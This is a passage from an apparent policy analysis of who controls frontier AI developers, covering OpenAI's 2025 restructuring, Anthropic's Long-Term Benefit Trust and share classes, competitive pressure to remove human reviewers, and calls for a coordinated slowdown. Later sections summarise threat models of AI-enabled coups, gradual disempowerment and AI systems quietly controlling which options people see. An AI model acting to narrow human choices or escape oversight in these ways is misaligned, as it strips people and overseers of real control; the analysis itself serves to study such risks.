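The board might have won if it had prepared better, for example by lining up a permanent successor, speaking to Microsoft and publishing a detailed case against Altman. The episode is also weak evidence about how a dispute over a dangerous model would end, because the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Some of the 700 employees might have refused to sign if the board had accused Altman of hiding a failed safety test. Still, the nonprofit's legal powers could not have made up for losing nearly all the staff.

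### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI wanted to restructure so it could raise money more easily, but it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They had this leverage because state attorneys general enforce the duties of charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under conditions the two officials had negotiated.

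- *Directors*: The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. It owns only 26% of the shares, so this power comes from special rights and not from the size of its stake.
- *Safety committee*: The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
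- *Safety decisions*: On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it.
- *Separate members*: Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, had to be people who do not sit on the commercial board.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law because it removes one of the interests that directors would otherwise have to balance. The committee's power to halt a release also goes well beyond the right of review in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

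The weak point is that many of the same people sit on both boards. If eight of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the commercial board, a majority of six would include at least four people voting to overrule their own board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", though she thought the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals had.

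The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Observers hear what the commercial directors hear, so both men can be well informed without being responsible for the company's profits. But they have only two votes, and the foundation needs a majority to remove anyone.

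Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee stop a release that the chief executive wanted, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was not clearly such a case. The terms of the agreement could also change. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a scholar who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price. The officials could refuse, but OpenAI is one of the most valuable companies in their states.

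### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Since 2023, Anthropic has had the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of its directors. The company has no parent charity. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
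| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote decides the other three, so the founders control those seats, but they cannot replace the Trust's directors through an ordinary shareholder vote. Four directors acting together could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trustees themselves cannot dismiss him or block a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their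 influence therefore depends on whom they put on the board and on the advice they give.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, the Trust has five posts, and a majority of the existing trustees fills each vacancy for a one-year term that can be renewed without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. This gives management a chance to comment on each appointment beforehand, but not to veto it. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on the nominating committee, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

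The Trust also lacked a majority in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most questions the Amodeis and the investors' director could have outvoted the Trust's directors. A motion to dismiss Amodei as chief executive would probably have given him a conflict, but a three-three vote would still not have removed him.

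Under the new charter, the Trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so whoever can withhold that approval can keep the Trust at three directors.

### Who can undo the Trust

Anthropic's original design for its Trust allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, in case the trustees turned out to be foolish or corrupt. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that the Trust would have strong protection against charter changes once it elected most of the board. It raised concerns, however, about changes to the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

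Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the agreement as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Before the listing, critics worried mainly that investors would get rid of the Trust, and in June Fortune still said a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Amazon and Google now hold stock without general votes, so the founders and staff look like the more important threat to the Trust. They may care more about the mission than Amazon does, but the Trust exists partly to restrain the company's management, and five of the seven founders could overrule it with the employees' agreement and no outside support.

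Outside stockholders would find it hard to enforce the agreement. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they sue, and keep at least that much until the case ends. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so 10% of the votes would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement. No public official has a role like that of the attorneys general at OpenAI.

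### What the listing left in place

Anthropic's November listing raised money without giving the buyers control. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies. After the sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares have no general vote. The public's shares have votes but cannot outweigh the founders' 50.1%, and Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing that percentage.

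Anthropic's seven founders control far more of the company than they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall, so the founders own around a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep the special share.

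The members of the founders' company decide its vote by majority. If they cannot agree, the share follows the split among the public's votes. The share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days. Four people can therefore direct the vote today, and if four founders left, two of the remaining three could. After the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which will slow any effort to replace the directors elected by shareholders.

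Suppliers may have more influence than their votes give them, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023, when it had no vote. Google could still provide Anthropic with another $10 billion in financing under certain conditions, and other suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

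Sharma argues that authority to pause is of little use unless the company can afford to pause, and suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from the end of September, or close to $18 billion every 90 days. With $117 billion from the share sales, it could pay for such a delay even if it lost all the revenue a new model would have brought in. Lack of cash would therefore be a poor excuse for releasing a model early in 2027, but it could become a better one later, because Anthropic has promised to spend around $900 billion in total and needs rapid growth to pay for it.

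### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Other AI developers belong to companies where the founder controls the shareholder vote and there is no trust or foundation. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report from August 2026. Outside investors have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg's majority is enough to defeat them even when every outside investor votes in favor. At SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk also has shares with extra votes.

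| Company | Who elects the directors | Who could replace an unwilling chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The commercial board, or the foundation by changing that board |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four), the founders' share (three) | Any four directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | The board, with Page and Brin's support |

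Meta's directors have a legal right to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could elect new directors who would reinstate him. Alphabet differs because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. The founders, Page and Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, so they could remove Pichai, though nobody has a similar check on them.

Investors have done little to discourage this. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have done slightly worse than comparable stocks. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because the founders of an outstanding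 company can demand better terms. But an investor who cares only about returns has little reason to insist on the power to overrule a founder.

### The case against trustees and directors

Critics doubt that these bodies know enough to overrule an executive. The four trustees at the time of Anthropic's listing were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. The Trust also depends on Anthropic for information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) noted that the company could withhold material from the trustees to protect customers' confidences or avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

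A defender can reply that trustees choose directors rather than evaluate models, so they need good judgement about people more than technical knowledge. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Neither built his career on AI research, but Narasimhan should know what it is like to abandon an expensive product after a bad test result. The trustees can also now request an outside review of a Risk Report.

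The doubts about independence are harder to answer. Anthropic describes the Trust as independent, and the trustees hold no stake in the company. But one of them, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. Still, a trustee who would like to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid a fight with its executives. The rule against owning shares does not remove that reason, but a ban on working for Anthropic for several years after leaving the Trust would.

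Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees, who may as a result care about the mission or trust the founders too much, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

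The Trust has never publicly removed a director or opposed management. Critics can take this as a lack of will, but Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting refusals applies here too, because executives who expect the board to object may drop a plan before proposing it. Minutes showing that the directors changed a plan would be better evidence than the absence of a public dispute, but Anthropic does not publish its board minutes.

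The founders' defence is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase KSL quotes from the prospectus. Their votes protect the company from investors who would sacrifice safety for better quarterly results. Unlike an ordinary chief executive, a founder with a secure majority can shelve a profitable model without fearing for control of the company. The same votes also protect the founders if they want to release the model. The arrangement at Anthropic therefore works best when the founders and the Trust disagree and the Trust's four seats are full, but it has not yet been publicly tested under those conditions.

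### When a company needs fewer people

In 2023 OpenAI's employees, rather than a shareholder or a court, reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. They had the power to do this because the company could not operate without them. AI agents that do the employees' work could weaken that power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize control of a country. It argues that people trying to take power illegitimately have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can replace them, leaders no longer need their consent. The report focuses especially on the heads of AI projects, who might control a large workforce of AI systems before anyone else has a comparable one, and who could train those systems to be loyal to them.

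The argument also applies to a company's ordinary crucial decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The executives still had the right to continue it, but doing so would have lost the company staff and damaged morale. If AI agents had been doing most of the work on Maven, the resignations would have harmed Google much less.

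The chance of a leak also depends on how many employees know about a problem. Suppose a company hides a serious safety failure, and each employee who knows about it independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If 500 employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.3%. If only 20 know because AI agents do the rest of the work, the chance is 18%.

The 2023 revolt partly supports this argument, because it shows that employees can have more real authority than a board. But they used it to defend the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, and many of them stood to gain financially from his return. If OpenAI had been highly automated, the few dozen employees who did not sign the letter might have been enough to keep the company going, and the board's decision could have stood. Automation would strengthen whoever controls the model weights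 and the computers that run them. In a dispute between a board and its chief executive, that could be either side, but it would probably be the one whose instructions the engineers with access choose to follow.

The Trust's position at Anthropic could change in the same way. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees' support to overrule it, a large staff helps protect the Trust. The founders would have to persuade a diverse group of 5,000 employees, some of whom would probably object and talk to journalists. Persuading 200 employees, most of them senior people who had worked with the founders for years, would be much easier, although the legal rule would be the same.

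There is little evidence that automation has already weakened employees. Davidson and colleagues rely on history and reasoning about future systems, not on measurements inside AI companies. Neither the OpenAI revolt nor Project Maven involved a largely automated workforce. In August 2026 Claude carried out none of Anthropic's measured research fully autonomously, so a mass resignation would still do serious damage. Companies could make this easier to study by reporting how many people must cooperate to train or release a model. If that number fell from hundreds to a dozen while revenue kept growing, the argument would have much better support.

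AI systems might take over some of the employees' role by refusing to take part. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants the model to behave, compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that power grabs have traditionally needed. It tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. A model that reliably did so would be harder to bribe or intimidate than an employee. But Anthropic's executives can change the document and retrain the model, and they would not have that kind of control over 700 employees who had signed a letter.

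## Does competition push people out of decisions?

Competition has already changed AI companies' timetables and some of their safety promises. Nobody has shown that it has taken a final decision, such as whether to release a model, away from the people who run a frontier developer. The claim that it will do so is a prediction about what happens to companies that keep careful reviewers when their rivals don't. If the prediction is right, a founder who controls every vote at a company could still feel unable to slow it down.

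### Why a faster rival matters

Human review takes time, so a company that skips it can answer customers and launch products sooner. If customers and investors then move to the faster company, the slower one has to copy it or shrink. Eventually few companies have people checking decisions, even if no manager wanted that result.

The weakest step in the argument concerns customers, who reward speed when mistakes do little harm or when somebody else suffers from them. A shopper may like an instant refund decision, but a hospital probably wouldn't switch to a heart monitor company because that company had stopped testing its monitors.

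An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows why it matters who pays for errors. Suppose an AI system decides cases for a company, and a person can check each one at a cost of $35. Review pays for the company when

*error rate × catch rate × the company's loss per error > cost of review*.

Suppose a company's AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a human reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error costs the company $10,000. Review is then worth $60 a case to the company, which is more than it costs, so the company keeps it. If the AI improves and errs in only 0.4% of cases, review is worth $24 a case, which is less than it costs, so the company drops it. But if each error also costs outsiders $50,000, review is still worth $144 a case to society as a whole.

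Across 100,000 cases, the company gains $1.1 million by dropping review, while outsiders lose $12 million from the 240 errors the reviewer would have caught. Review loses the company money when the AI's error rate is below about 0.58%, but it still benefits the company and outsiders combined until the rate falls below about 0.1%. The example leaves out correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and counting them would weaken the case for review.

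A monopoly would make the same calculation and also drop the reviewer. Competition adds the cost of losing customers to a faster rival. With the AI that errs in 1% of cases, review earns the company $25 a case after costs. But if review takes a day, 5% of customers might leave for a rival that answers at once. If each customer brings in $600 of profit, that delay costs the company an average of $30 a case, so review now loses it $5 a case. The table shows the company's gain per case, compared with a market in which neither company reviews anything.

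| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | $25 | −$5 |
| Company skips review | $30 | $0 |

The company earns $5 more by skipping review, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn nothing extra, although each would have gained $25 a case if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on how readily customers leave. If only 4% left, delay would cost $24 a case and both companies would keep their reviewers.

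Managers can't escape such a trap just by recognizing it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI and know exactly how much consumer spending the lost wages will remove. They still automate more than is best for them as a group, because each keeps all its savings on wages but bears only part of the fall in spending. The model is about jobs, but a company that drops its reviewers can gain in the same way while others share the harm.

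### When checking costs more than the work

Review can also become too expensive even if accuracy doesn't improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power quickly lowers the cost of automation, but the cost of verification depends on human time. The paper uses the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In the example above, if the agent took on longer cases that cost $70 each to check, the company would drop review even at the 1% error rate.

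Ease of checking could explain which AI products sold first. Catalini and colleagues point out that people can check a chatbot's reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. They expect companies to keep deploying AI as tasks get longer and harder to check, because a company gains from the extra output while the risk from unchecked work falls partly on others.

Like Bainbridge, they expect a shortage of capable reviewers, because automation removes the junior jobs where people learn to review. Meanwhile, experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that may replace them.

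Having one AI system check another looks like a cheap solution, but the two may share blind spots and give false confidence. AI review can still be better than poor human review, as it was in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

This economic theory does not measure how many companies have stopped checking, and it treats the cost of review as something companies mostly have to accept. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, puts more of the blame on product design. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they finish, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Users then get a long, fast stream of plans and tool calls that they can't follow. Even a company with no competitors could build such a product, and competing companies could make agents easier to supervise if buyers asked for that.

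### The Production Web and gradual disempowerment

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described the Production Web, a scenario of where competition between automated companies might lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), includes it among its forecasting scenarios.

In one scenario, companies first adopt software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and companies use it to replace people at every level, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that hold back lose business to automated ones, which negotiate and produce faster. The automated companies increasingly trade materials, construction and machinery with one another, until they can expand with little human help. People eventually realise that this economy is using up resources they need to live, but by then they depend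 on it too heavily to turn it off.

People lose control in this story without any machine rebelling. Each company buys a product that works, and each purchase makes sense to the people who approve it. The story assumes that AI can run whole supply chains, that governments fail to intervene in time, and that owners can't or won't change course. Critch offered it to illustrate how people could lose control, not to predict that they will.

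Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the more general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Like Davidson and colleagues in their report on coups, they start from people's power to refuse. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI does the work, these institutions can neglect people's interests with little consequence to themselves, even if everyone keeps the same legal rights. The effects can also reinforce one another. For example, a highly automated industry could use its profits to lobby for rules that make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

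People would still own the companies. Shareholders could order the directors to keep human reviewers, and voters could demand laws that require them. But shareholders who gave that order at one company would lose money to its rivals, and they might depend on AI for information about how the company was doing. A law is more likely to work because it can bind all the competitors in a country at once. But countries compete too, and a government may fear that strict rules will send business abroad.

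### RAND's model of how people lose control

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tries to make this kind of loss measurable. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power. On a board of five that votes by simple majority, any three directors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

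Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency, and the board of five can illustrate each.

- *Disenfranchisement*: fewer people take part. If the board shrinks to three people, two can decide what previously took three.
- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems join the group. If they take two of the five seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions contain an AI, although none can do without a person. With a third AI seat, the AI members can win a vote by themselves.
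- *Agenda control*: AI chooses what the group considers. Five people keep all the votes, but they see only the options that a system has selected for them.

Agenda control is the hardest to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. The chief executive in the earlier takeover example could therefore choose freely among three bids and never consider walking away.

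In the model's mathematical end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one all-powerful person, so the end state doesn't necessarily put machines in charge. If the coalition consists of AI systems, Boudreaux sees several obstacles to people regaining control: the systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many processes would be costly.

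These results assume that an AI system can count as a participant in a decision and that an observer can tell whose agreement really settles it. The second assumption is hard to meet inside a company. The purchasing manager who approves 200 contracts a day belongs to every decisive coalition on paper, because nothing takes effect without her, but she has very little influence. An auditor who only counted signatures would miss this loss of human agency. The end state also follows from the model's structure, so it is not an estimate of how likely companies are to reach it.

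Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as critical infrastructure. A minimum that applied to every competitor would also address the prisoner's dilemma, because no company could win customers by removing its reviewers first.

### What gives companies a reason to keep people

In the cost example, the company dropped review at the 0.4% error rate because outsiders bore most of the damage. Liability can shift some of that loss back to the company. If one victim in ten recovered the full $50,000, the company's average loss per error would rise from $10,000 to $15,000, and review would be worth $36 a case, just above its cost. If only 5% did, the same share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, review would be worth $30 and the company would still drop it. Liability can therefore work even when most victims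 recover nothing, but it fails if hardly anyone can use it.

Courts have sometimes made companies pay for their software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only a few hundred dollars, so the airline had more reason to fix the chatbot than to have a person read its replies.

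Insurers that cover an AI system's errors can have a similar effect by charging more for decisions that no person has reviewed, or by refusing to cover them. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company without cover has to bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to check the system's decisions. But if one mistake could bankrupt the company anyway, the risk of an even larger claim gives it little more reason to check, and the victims may go unpaid.

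Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules that make companies pay for rare but severe harm, so that careless firms can't outcompete careful ones. They also think verification could become a company's best defence against competitors. When every supplier can produce a contract or a design almost for free, customers may pay more for one that somebody competent has checked and will stand behind. Competition would then favour companies with reviewers, contrary to the usual argument, but only if customers can tell whether the work was really checked or just signed.

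Some companies have brought people back after automating. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts linked to a new voice bot and conceded that it still needed those jobs.

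Both companies brought staff back because they noticed the damage themselves. Callers complain about bad service, and a bank can see its phone queues grow. A rejected job applicant or a patient who never appeals gives a company much less reason to reconsider. Those staff also answered customers' questions, so these cases are weak evidence of whether companies would bring people back to approve crucial decisions.

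### How slowly organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and many crucial decisions are open-ended.

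A manufacturer that wants an AI system to choose its suppliers must first record what its buyers know about each supplier, give the system access to old databases, rewrite contracts and settle who answers for mistakes. Earlier technologies also spread slowly for such reasons. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt their plants around them. A similar delay with AI would give courts, insurers and legislators time to respond before people lost much control.

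This is a good objection to forecasts that competition will soon push people out of decisions at ordinary companies. It is less reassuring about frontier developers, whose staff work mostly in software and get the newest models first. By Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. And if competition rewards companies for removing reviewers, a bank may still end up without them, even if that takes 20 years.

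### What a study of four AI companies found

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for signs of competitive pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Ethics suppression occurs when a company keeps its formal ethics or safety oversight but that oversight loses influence over decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. A review team can lose influence without anyone acting in bad faith, for example because it gets less time or has nobody senior to take its objections to.

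Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. He sorted the evidence on each of four companies by its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, the ability to escalate concerns, and the outcome. He counted something as a pattern only if several independent sources supported it. All four had visible structures for responsible AI, but these were often only advisory and could not change major decisions under pressure. He concluded that competition shortened the time for review.

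The study's design makes that conclusion hard to test. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and already had documented disputes over governance or ethics, so finding both at all four doesn't show that one caused the other. A stronger design would include companies under less competitive pressure, or compare the same review team before and after a rival's launch.

The cases also vary in how well they support the claim about competition. Google dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race, so the race can't explain their departures. (Mitchell is a co-author of the paper on AI agents and human oversight discussed above.) Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk. He acknowledges that he coded all the material alone, conducted no interviews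 and saw no internal records. The study's distinction between having a review team and listening to it is more useful than its evidence about the effects of competition.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has given more direct evidence by explaining how its rivals affect its commitments. In February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

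Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in its announcement. It said that uncertain test results had made it hard to convince others of the danger, and that the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. It also said that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND finding that defending model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

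The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem stronger.

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic now promises in relation to competitors. The first two rows below concern models powerful enough to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The appendix doesn't cover the situation in the last row.

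| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
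| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

Competitive pressure is greatest in the last situation, and a single careless rival is enough to create it. Even in the first situation, how long Anthropic delays depends on its rivals. If it had a four-month lead and needed a year to make its model safe, its promise to delay could lapse after about four months. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

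There is a reasonable case for these conditions. If a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the same dangerous model a few months later with fewer precautions. The careful developer would also lose revenue and influence that it could have used to improve safety. But every developer can think of itself as the careful one. If each continues because it distrusts the others, together they create the race that they all give as their reason for continuing.

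If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and cites competitors as part of its reason for going ahead, it must defend that reasoning publicly. In its Risk Report, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These cases show that competition can weaken a company's commitments. But people at Anthropic wrote the new policy and knew what they were giving up, so the change doesn't show that they lost control of the decision. An executive who approves a release early because a rival is about to launch has worse options, but she still makes the decision. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a frontier developer can slow some of its work without waiting for others, at least after a serious incident.

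### Calls to slow down together

If no company wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signers had seen this pressure firsthand, though they also wanted to persuade the government to act.

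OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a blog post in early September, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments and outside auditors to enforce the kind of framework that each company now writes for itself. But he also thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, an argument any developer could use as a reason not to stop first.

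On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also called for independent safety auditors and global cooperation on rules (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

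Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as the four biggest AI labs putting safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost". However, the statements required little of the labs, since none of the four had publicly committed to a particular pace. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise that the others keep, so a workable agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

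An agreement between companies to slow down might also be illegal. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers across the country, allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They object to competitors agreeing on this privately, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

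The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse the same essay may share an opinion without having agreed to anything. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not be enough to defend it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Joint safety tests might be easier to defend than an agreed pace, since companies in many industries set common technical standards.

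Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting the work. The antitrust risk may still make company lawyers cautious about what their executives say to one another. A government rule that bound every developer would avoid both this risk and the fear of careless rivals, but President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation that month.

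## Can outsiders verify that people are in control at AI firms?

Outsiders can check some of what AI firms claim about the risk from their models, but they can check much less about how people at those firms make decisions. Since October 2026, evaluators from METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's pace of research, have worked in Anthropic's offices. California requires large developers to publish how they manage the worst risks. Neither arrangement guarantees that an outsider can tell whether the executive who approved a decision understood it. Any agreement between rivals to slow down would depend on the same kind of checking.

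### What an outsider would need to see

Suppose a company announces that its chief executive approved a new model for internal use after weighing the safety evidence. An outsider could test that claim with five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Who approved what, when, and on what conditions | Staff may write them afterwards to fit the outcome |
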